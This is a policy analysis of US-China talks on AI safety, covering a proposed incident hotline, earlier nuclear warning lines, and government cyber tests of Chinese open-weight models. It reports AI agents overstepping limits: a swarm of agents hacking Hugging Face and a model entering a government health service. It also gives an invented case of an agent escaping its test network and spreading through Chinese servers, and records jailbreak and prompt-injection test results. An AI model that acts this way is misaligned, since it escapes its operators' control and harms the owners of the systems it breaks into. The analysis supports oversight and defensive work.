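Bessent's first priority is to keep the United States ahead in AI, but he also wants China's help with dangers that an American lead cannot remove. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). In May he had said he did not think there would be any talks if China were leading. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world".

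By November his tone was more diplomatic, though his order of priorities was much the same. The Straits Times reported that he spoke of the need to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

He wants to discuss the dangers of AI agents that nobody can control and of non-state actors with cyber and biological weapons capabilities. After the September summit, he said future talks could cover protocols for responding to both, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Both governments have reason to fear these dangers, and neither would have to slow its AI development to discuss them.

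A strict promise to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists would require more change from China than from the United States. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, leading Chinese developers would have to change how they release their models, while leading American developers could mostly carry on as before.

Officials in Washington do not all want the same thing from the dialogue. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kratsios worries about where a dialogue may lead. In November, the State Department was organising a coalition on AI supply chains while Bessent prepared for Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the government moved in the same week to stop several countries from giving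 Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips.

These moves may be a single policy of cooperating on accidents and competing on everything else. Bessent means roughly this when he says the aim is to "de-risk, not to decouple". A Chinese negotiator would still want to know whether a promise from Bessent binds the departments that control chips and alliances.

Congress has less influence while the two governments are only talking, because neither house has to approve talks. Semafor reported in May that even lawmakers who saw value in a channel were wary of trusting China, and that others thought talks could backfire. Senator Andy Kim wanted to see the details first, but there are still few.

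### What Beijing is after

Chinese officials want equal standing. Guo called for a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also asked for reciprocity at a New York dinner in November where Bessent spoke too. Bessent has also used the word, but mostly about trade, where he wants Americans to produce more and Chinese consumers to buy more. Chinese officials probably also mean an end to restrictions that apply only to China. The two delegations could easily sign a statement supporting reciprocity and then disagree about whether export controls violate it.

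Xi himself has asked that AI stay under human control, a request he repeated in Shenzhen on 19 November. He describes China's domestic policy in similar terms, saying that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". The request is easy for him to make, because the Communist Party wants to keep any powerful technology under its supervision. It is also hard for Washington to refuse. But Xi has not said whether he means human control of weapons, of software agents or of the way companies train models.

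China also wants the United States to stop organising other countries against it. In mid-November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026). The nine belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on economic security in the age of AI. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) places the declaration in the context of competition with China.

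The declaration covers the goods, software, materials and knowledge that go into AI, as well as ports, communications and energy supplies. As described, it deals with access to what is needed to build AI and does not set safety rules for models. The State Department plans joint working groups to follow up on the declaration.

On 16 November, a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the leaders' meeting. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" small circles in the field, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in communication. Beijing went ahead with the summit three days later despite objecting to the coalition, so it does not seem to require that such groups end before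 it will talk.

### The two agendas

China has not published an official agenda for the dialogue. The closest thing is a list that 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a state-media account, published soon after the September summit. It names three directions for the November round and draws on conversations with people involved in AI relations on both sides. The government can disown ideas that such an account floats, but this one had a source on the Chinese negotiating side, so the list probably reflects official thinking.

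Its first proposal is to grade AI risks by type and severity. The two governments would have to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The second is a set of rules for reporting incidents. The account argues that nobody could learn how the risks develop without a collection of reported cases. Both proposals resemble parts of China's 2025 action plan, so they are less likely to be just one commentator's ideas.

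The last proposal could mean either a bilateral or a multilateral framework. Its heading describes placing AI governance in a broader framework of exchanges between China and the United States, but the summary above Wallstreetcn's republished version describes the framework as "multilateral". The paragraph under the heading calls for China to take a full part in discussions and for more countries to be heard. Washington might accept a broader bilateral framework, but it would almost certainly refuse a multilateral one.

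| Subject | 玉渊谭天 | Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risks | Agree on grades and definitions first | Start from named threats: uncontrollable agents, and cyber and biological weapons capabilities reaching non-state actors |
| Incidents | Rules on what to report, how fast, what to share and what follows if a side does not report | A direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, and possibly protocols for responding to critical threats |
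| Testing before release | Not on the list | Exchange of best practices |
| Human control | Not on the list, though Xi has called for it | Exchange of best practices |
| Other countries | More of them should have a say | No role in the dialogue; in May he wanted to spread American practices to them |

The lists agree most closely on incidents, where they differ on how much to write down. On risks, one side would start with definitions and the other with named threats. Agreeing on definitions can take years, and a government that dislikes the subject can use the process to delay. Starting with named threats is quicker, but the two sides may discover during an emergency that they disagree about whether it qualifies. A sensible compromise would be to define only the two threats that Bessent has named, since one of them, loss of control, is also an example on the Chinese list.

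玉渊谭天 also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said federal cooperation might be slow and suggested that California could go first to build trust. Most of the leading American developers are based in the state, so its officials have knowledge that would be useful in such talks. They could exchange experience with Chinese counterparts but could not commit the federal government.

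### Whether to talk at all

Americans who oppose the talks argue that if the United States is ahead in AI, China would learn more from a technical exchange than it would reveal. The talks would also give China the status of one of two powers that settle the matter between them, and a regular occasion to complain about chips. Any resulting limits might bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, because American companies face courts and a free press at home. Senator Richard Blumenthal's expectation of intellectual property theft fits this argument.

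Former officials reply that refusing to talk would leave Washington with less information. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint", as Chow reported in July. She said that if the United States shut itself out, it would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument does not depend on the talks producing an agreement.

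American companies publish a great deal about how they test their models, and Chinese companies publish the models themselves, so each side can already study the other's technology without a meeting. Each side has much more trouble learning how the other government would react to an incident, who would make the decisions and what it fears. Because the Chinese system is more closed, Washington probably has more to gain than Beijing from discussing these questions. But it also has more to lose from detailed exchanges about how its best models work. The objection is therefore a better reason to limit the agenda than to stay away from the talks.

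Chinese doubts draw on what Americans have said in public, including Bessent's remarks in May about America's lead in AI and American values. A Hong Kong newspaper printed remarks in which Chu defended dialogue partly as a way to find weaknesses to exploit. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to use safety talks to study a rival and to write rules that preserve its advantage.

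American actions have added to the same suspicion. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that in late July, while officials were preparing the talks, the administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as threats to national security. The distillation accusations, which Beijing called technological hegemony, came the same month as the September summit. The new chip limits and the San Francisco declaration followed during the week of the next summit.

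The best reply to these doubts is that the dangers on Bessent's list would also hurt China. An AI agent out of control, or a criminal with a powerful hacking tool, could do damage in Shanghai regardless of why Washington raised the subject. Beijing can also easily test American motives by proposing reporting rules that apply equally to both sides. If Washington refuses them, Chinese sceptics will have better evidence for their doubts than a television interview. At the New York dinner, Xie Feng made the more general case that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation".

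### What each country requires at home

Neither government can promise much abroad that it does not already require, or at least encourage, at home. At the federal level, the United States asks less of its developers than China does. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but Asia Society describes it as voluntary, contested and incomplete. An American delegation could describe the process but could not promise that every developer will go through it.

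Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Registrations are routine. The business outlet Yicai listed three new ones in Shanghai at the start of June 2026 and two in Beijing in mid-July. The assessments deal largely with what a chatbot tells Chinese users, including banned content. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

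Xi said in July that China would improve its laws and standards for AI, so its rules may expand to cover more dangerous abilities. For now, the Chinese government uses its power to stop products mainly to police content. The American government is building voluntary tests for dangerous abilities. A joint promise to test models for such abilities before release would require new rules in both countries.

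## How an incident channel would work

A warning line between two governments needs less new law than a joint promise to test models would, but it needs many practical decisions. Someone has to notice a problem, judge that it is serious, write to the right office in the other capital and get an answer. By mid-November 2026 the two governments had not published rules for any of these steps.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure that neither side can enforce. Its value therefore depends on whether officials use it when they are frightened or angry, and previous warning lines have a mixed record on that.

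### Earlier warning lines

Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on having to give his telegrams to a runner and hope the man didn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, and each side wrote in its own language. Operators tested the line every hour. Leaders used it in the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ruhl cautions that its effect is hard to measure because most of the messages are secret.

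In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, a government could send a warning before it knew the cause. Either side could also ask the other for information. In 1987 they added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed offices in both capitals that handle routine notifications.

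The closest precedent for reporting an accident that crosses borders is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April that year, and the Soviet government announced it only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and both the United States and China have joined it. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if a radioactive release may reach them, and to keep a contact point available at all hours.

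The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and at least one government has probably failed to report one. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source, and no country ever reported an accident.

The United States and China have had a hotline since 1998 and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China did not answer American calls on the hotline after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to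 speak to his Chinese counterpart, who did not take the call. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

The military line has sometimes worked. Ruhl cites reports that General Mark Milley used it in 2020 to reassure a Chinese general who feared an American surprise attack. Beijing seems to have answered when it wanted reassurance but not when it felt wronged. This is a bad sign for an AI channel, because Beijing would feel wronged again if an American AI agent damaged Chinese computers.

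### Noticing an incident

The company that runs a misbehaving model will often be the first to know, unless the owner of the computers it breaks into notices sooner. A government will often learn of the incident only if one of them reports it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recounts that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, in July 2026. A month earlier, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

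As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two of the Chinese rules. Providers of generative AI must "promptly" inform the authorities when they find illegal content or misuse, and providers of deepfake services have a similar duty. These two rules might not cover an unreleased agent that escapes from a laboratory.

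A California law passed in September 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Even 24 hours is a long time when software is spreading between computers. The September US-China agreement doesn't change these deadlines, since neither government's text mentions a duty for companies.

### Deciding whether it counts

Neither text defines an "incident", and the American proposal to cover threats to national security does not specify who decides what counts as a threat. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) identifies this as the main unsettled dispute. China wants reciprocity and does not want one side to set the standard for both.

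Negotiators could build the threshold on any of four things:

| Threshold | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done, such as deaths or damage above a set sum | Easy to check, with few false alarms | The warning comes after the damage |
| Capability shown, such as a model that can break into banks | Gives the other side the most time to prepare | Reveals how good the sender's best model is, and could apply to every major new model |
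| Loss of control, when a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it | Both governments fear it, and it can come before any damage | Minor cases are common |
| Cross-border effect, when the trouble has reached the other country or probably will | Limits alerts to what the other side needs to know | In the first hours nobody may know where the software has gone |

Loss of control has the most political support as a subject for the channel. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) describes the planned hotline as a way to deal with risks such as runaway agents, which are also on the Chinese list of subjects for the talks. But if loss of control alone were enough to trigger an alert, officials would receive far too many and soon stop reading them. Huxiu cites CLTR, a British organisation that counted 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, or about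 ten a day.

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, set a much higher bar. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and would also exclude the Australian case. A line reserved for such events might go unused for years.

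The best rule would probably require an alert when an AI system is out of control, stolen or in the hands of criminals, and its effects have reached the other country or are likely to. The nuclear convention similarly covers releases that have not yet crossed a border but might. The amount of harm would determine how urgent the alert is, not whether to send one. New capabilities are better left to regular meetings, where officials have time to decide how much to reveal.

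*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI risk to disease. The comparison supports early warning, because health officials report a suspicious cluster of cases before they know how many people will die.

Each government would send alerts about its own models, according to Bessent's description in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. This creates another gap. If a gang in a third country alters a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack American hospitals, Beijing can reasonably say that the model is no longer Chinese. Ruhl imagines a similar case in which China learns that an advanced system in a third country has begun to gather money and probe critical infrastructure. A rule requiring governments to share what they know, regardless of where the model came from, would cover both cases.

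### Who sends and who receives

The trade teams run the dialogue, but neither government has said who will run the channel. Huxiu notes that no Chinese body has clearly taken responsibility for it. Bessent and He Lifeng can settle the political questions, but other people will have to staff the channel around the clock.

Elmgren and Koh propose that the State Department host the American end, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear notification system, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, or the CAC could lead.

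They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are usually among the first that Beijing cuts when relations worsen. They also hope, perhaps optimistically, that the CAC could pass a warning to technical staff without first sending it to political leaders. The CAC is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and an official who answers Washington without permission takes a personal risk. Both governments would have to give their duty officers written authority to send and acknowledge a first factual notice.

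The specialists disagree about which channel should handle military accidents. Ruhl wants the line to cover both civilian and military systems. He gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell the Chinese military that anything the drone does is unintended. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would adapt existing defence channels for AI accidents in the physical world. Their approach is more practical, since the two militaries already plan an arrangement on crisis communication and a civilian desk would know little about drones. But a duty officer who receives a message meant for the other line must be able to pass it on at once.

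### What the message contains

Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts. Arguments over blame, exchanges of intelligence and disputes about AI policy would go elsewhere. They suggest building a standard form from existing schemes, such as the common framework for reporting AI incidents from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A first notice would need only a few items:

- when and where someone noticed the trouble
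- what kind of system it is, who runs it and whether they can still stop it
- what it is doing, and which computers it has reached or may reach
- technical traces that help the other side find it, such as network addresses and file names
- what the sender has done and what it wants the recipient to do
- how sure the sender is of each point, and when the next message will come

The sender does not have to reveal the model's parameters, how the company trained it or who the victims are. The technical traces are the most useful item but the hardest to share, because they reveal how well the sender can monitor its own networks.

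### How fast it must go

Bessent spoke of swift notification but gave no time limit. The nuclear agreements use "immediately" and "forthwith", which are strict standards, but compliance with them is hard to check. A fixed limit is easier to check, though it may encourage officials to wait until the deadline.

Negotiators also need to agree on when the time limit for sending a notice starts. If it starts when the government finds out, a company can wait a week to report an incident without anyone breaking the rule, but if it starts when the company finds out, the government is answerable for a delay it did not know about. The simplest solution is to put both times in the notice. A limit of a few hours after the government finds out seems realistic if the first message can be incomplete. The Defense Telephone Link is too slow for this, because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

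### Confirmation and follow-up

The two governments have published nothing about how to acknowledge a message. A machine can confirm within seconds that one has arrived. A person then has to confirm that they have read and understood it, which is harder across two languages and two sets of technical terms. The glossary that American and Chinese experts published in 2024 would help.

The two governments would also have to settle what they owe each other after the first notice. Godek and Elmgren propose consultation and a joint review after each incident, modelled on the talks between the two countries' armed forces on avoiding accidents at sea. A review would give the governments a reason to send the later, more routine messages, including notice that the danger is over.

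Workshop slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish between continuous sharing of safety knowledge, formal reporting of particular incidents, and incident response. The agreed channel covers only reporting, so each country would still have to clean up its own computers after an incident.

### An invented case, hour by hour

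Suppose a company in California is testing an unreleased AI agent that finds and repairs faults in software. It is 10 p.m. on a Friday in November, which is 1 a.m. on Saturday in Washington and 2 p.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

- Hour 0: The agent finds a way out of its test network. Using passwords that someone left in public code, it enters the servers of a cloud company in Chengdu. It installs small programs there that copy themselves to neighbouring machines.
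- Hour 2: Engineers in Chengdu see logins from American addresses. They take this for a break-in by a foreign spy agency and tell the Chinese authorities so.
- Hour 3: An alarm sounds in California, and the engineer on duty stops the agent. The programs in Chengdu keep spreading without it. The company's lawyers spend four hours discussing whether to tell the government, since no federal law requires them to.
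- Hour 7: The company calls CAISI. Officials agree that the trouble has crossed a border, but nobody has been hurt and the agreement does not say whether harm is necessary. An intelligence official objects that a notice would give China the details of a working attack. The argument lasts three hours.
- Hour 10: Washington sends the notice. It is midnight in Beijing. If the line ends in an office that opens on Monday at nine, the message waits for 33 hours. If it ends at a staffed desk, confirmation takes minutes.
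- Hour 11: Chinese officials now have an American notice of an accident and a Chengdu report of an attack. Some of them suspect that the notice is a cover story. It lists the file names of the hidden programs, which a spy agency would be unlikely to give away.
- Hour 14: Engineers in Chengdu have removed most of the programs. They also find some in a hospital's booking system, and Beijing has to decide whether to tell the Americans about it.
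- Hour 24: Washington sends a second message with every address the agent contacted. The list includes two companies in Shanghai that had noticed nothing.

In this example, people in the United States spend seven of the first ten hours discussing whether to send the message. Sending it takes almost no time, so a faster line would hardly help. A clear threshold and a duty to inform the government would save most of those seven hours.

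The engineer in California could stop the agent because its model ran on the company's own computers. If the agent had used an open-weight model and installed copies of it on each server, no single company could have stopped them all.

### How the channel could fail

The most likely failure is that one side goes silent, as has often happened. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks a notification system is easily achievable but doubts that the two countries will use it well. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a veteran American diplomat makes the same point about earlier arrangements and recalls that Beijing suspended several sets of talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

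The usual remedy is to use the channel regularly when there is no emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit organisation, wants the two governments to get used to talking before a crisis (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). Elmgren and Koh also recommend regular non-emergency messages, formal recognition and a procedure for renewing the arrangement. A weekly test would show within days if one side had stopped answering. Neither measure can force an angry government to reply, so the agreement should also state that the channel stays open when other talks stop.

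Beijing shows some signs of being more willing than before. Elmgren and Koh report that China's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and after the May summit Xi called for making good use of diplomatic and military channels. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the September emphasis on crisis management as an effort to make the calmer relationship last, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

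In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that either government could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two have no shared criteria for giving notice. Huxiu, citing CNN, describes a false alarm in the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. An American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

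An alert system would not have caught that error, because the Americans did not know they had made one. A right to ask questions, as in the 1971 agreement, might have helped if Washington had been willing to reveal its suspicion and believe the answer. The remedy for ordinary false alarms is to state how certain each fact is, have technical staff read the message, and make the message easy to withdraw.

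Both governments have a reason to say too little, because they fear revealing weaknesses. Reporting a stolen model also means admitting poor security, and the other side could quote the report when it next bans the company's products. Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing centre that takes part in the Track 2 talks, worries about a cycle of this kind. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. Rules that keep notices confidential and do not treat them as admissions of fault would help. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with "selective sharing", in which each side shares limited information about incidents, possibly starting with what is already public.

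Companies may also keep incidents from their own governments, leaving those governments with nothing to share. Harjani told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was the missing element. Godek and Elmgren propose bringing industry representatives into the working groups, which would at least give companies a known contact. A domestic duty to report would help more, especially in the United States, if it applied as soon as staff discovered a problem and protected companies that reported early. Verifying that the other government's reports are complete is a separate problem.

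### How much to agree before starting

Specialists disagree about how many rules the two governments need before they open the line. The state-media account 玉渊谭天 wants firm reporting rules, so that the system is more than a verbal promise. Most of the American experts would start with less. At a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October, Chan recommended a "piecemeal solution" that the governments could build on over time, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

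Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped that the November round would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Chan considered both feasible and stressed that approval from the top matters in China. Kelly and Beall made IST's case in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they argue that working together on risks neither country can manage alone is not a concession.

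Starting small is the better approach, mainly because detailed rules would take months and the companies are not waiting. Elmgren and Koh similarly argue that the channel should not wait for better domestic reporting systems, which are immature in both countries. But the Chinese commentators are right that a channel without a reporting threshold invites the three-hour argument in the invented case. A reasonable first version would name one staffed office in each capital, schedule a weekly test message and cover only incidents in which an AI system is out of its operators' control and has reached the other country. The governments could add deadlines and other kinds of incident after exchanging a few real notices.

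## Exchanging ways to test AI models

Tests can find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, while an incident notice goes out only after something has gone wrong. The Straits Times reported in November that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange testing practices. That exchange could range from a shared list of definitions to Chinese engineers running experiments on an unreleased American model, though no American official has offered that access.

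| What the sides could exchange | Example | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What it means for a model to carry out a cyberattack "autonomously" | Almost nothing |
| Test procedures | How many attempts a model gets, with which tools, and whether its safeguards are on | Little, since much of this is already public |
| Results | The score of a named model on a named test | How strong the model is and where it fails |
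| Test questions | The tasks themselves and the program that scores them | Material for training a model in the ability that the test measures |
| Access to models | An account on the developer's servers, or a copy of the parameters | At worst, the model itself |

The order is approximate. Results for an unreleased model can be more sensitive than a set of old test questions, and anyone can already download an open-weight model.

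### The American testing centre

CAISI, a part of NIST that began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, would probably handle the American side of an exchange. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its role in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). It has since changed its name again to match the terms Trump uses, but it published its assessments of Chinese models up to September 2026 as CAISI.

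NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. They include leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examining "adversary" systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour, and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A Chinese official who reads this page before a meeting will wonder whether the Americans want to compare testing methods or dictate them.

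Many of the centre's methods are public. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. NIST is now taking comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. An American delegation could share these documents immediately. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the delegation would need permission to share it.

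### What CAISI found in Chinese models

On 17 September, CAISI published its latest assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues also tested the model themselves for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

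CAISI had described its methods at length in July, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the previous model's parameters and ran them on its own servers, so it needed nothing from Z.ai. It then set GLM-5.2 and several American models the same tasks. These are some of the scores, in per cent, next to two Anthropic models:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
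|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public) | Turn a known software flaw into a working attack | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (public) | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Repair faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |

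GLM-5.2 matched the American models on science questions but was far behind them at building cyberattacks. CAISI rated the model's overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The safeguards had mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals). But when testers asked it to build attacks without saying what they were for, it refused none of the ten tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI also tried to hijack the model while it worked as an office assistant by hiding hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none of the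 31 public attacks succeeded.

Two weeks later CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

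Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious outcome is when a model runs code of its own choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest models did it on about half of the 41 tasks.

CAISI is not neutral, and two of its choices affect the comparison. It switched off the American models' outer safeguards when measuring ability, which is the right way to find a model's maximum, but ordinary customers never use those versions. It also avoided Z.ai's own service, where the safeguards may work differently, as its report acknowledges. CAISI did check that it was running Z.ai's model properly by reproducing the company's published scores on two tests.

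Other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a separate index on which GLM-5.3 also ranked first among open-weight models.

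Such results go out of date quickly. On 8 December, UK AISI reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 on a new set of simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Kimi model refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. If the two governments exchanged results only once a year, most of the results would describe models that people had stopped using.

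### How Chinese developers answered

Z.ai has responded mostly with its own test results, which placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks no developer had seen. Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2.

The Chinese developer Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the same public cyber test the US government was using. It reported a score of 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, it claimed a narrow lead of 84.5% to 83.8%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company also held back the model's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

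The scores are hard to compare, though. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the company ran three revisions of each ExploitBench task and counted everything the model achieved in any of them, which can only raise the score compared with averaging the three. CAISI used its own version of the test, and its figures for GLM-5.2 differ, at 21.4% in the first July report and 24% in the second. Exchanging test procedures would help clear up differences like these without revealing secrets.

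Some Chinese commentary rejects the premise of such assessments. In September Huxiu carried a Chinese translation of a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. In their introduction, the translators described the alleged threats as material for lobbying Washington to hold China back.

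Such critics can point to CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published by NIST (2025). It found that the safest of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. It also measured how often the models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. The jailbreak result concerns misuse, which worries both governments. American negotiators would be wise to leave the findings on narratives out of a technical exchange, because they amount to a complaint about Chinese politics.

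### How China tests

No single Chinese body matches CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents China at meetings of national safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no regulatory power. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, runs its own safety benchmarks.

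The national cybersecurity standards committee's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets detailed requirements for the mandatory assessments of chatbot content. A company needs a set of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model has to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. The questions cover subjects such as subversion and discrimination, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking, for example into banks' computer systems.

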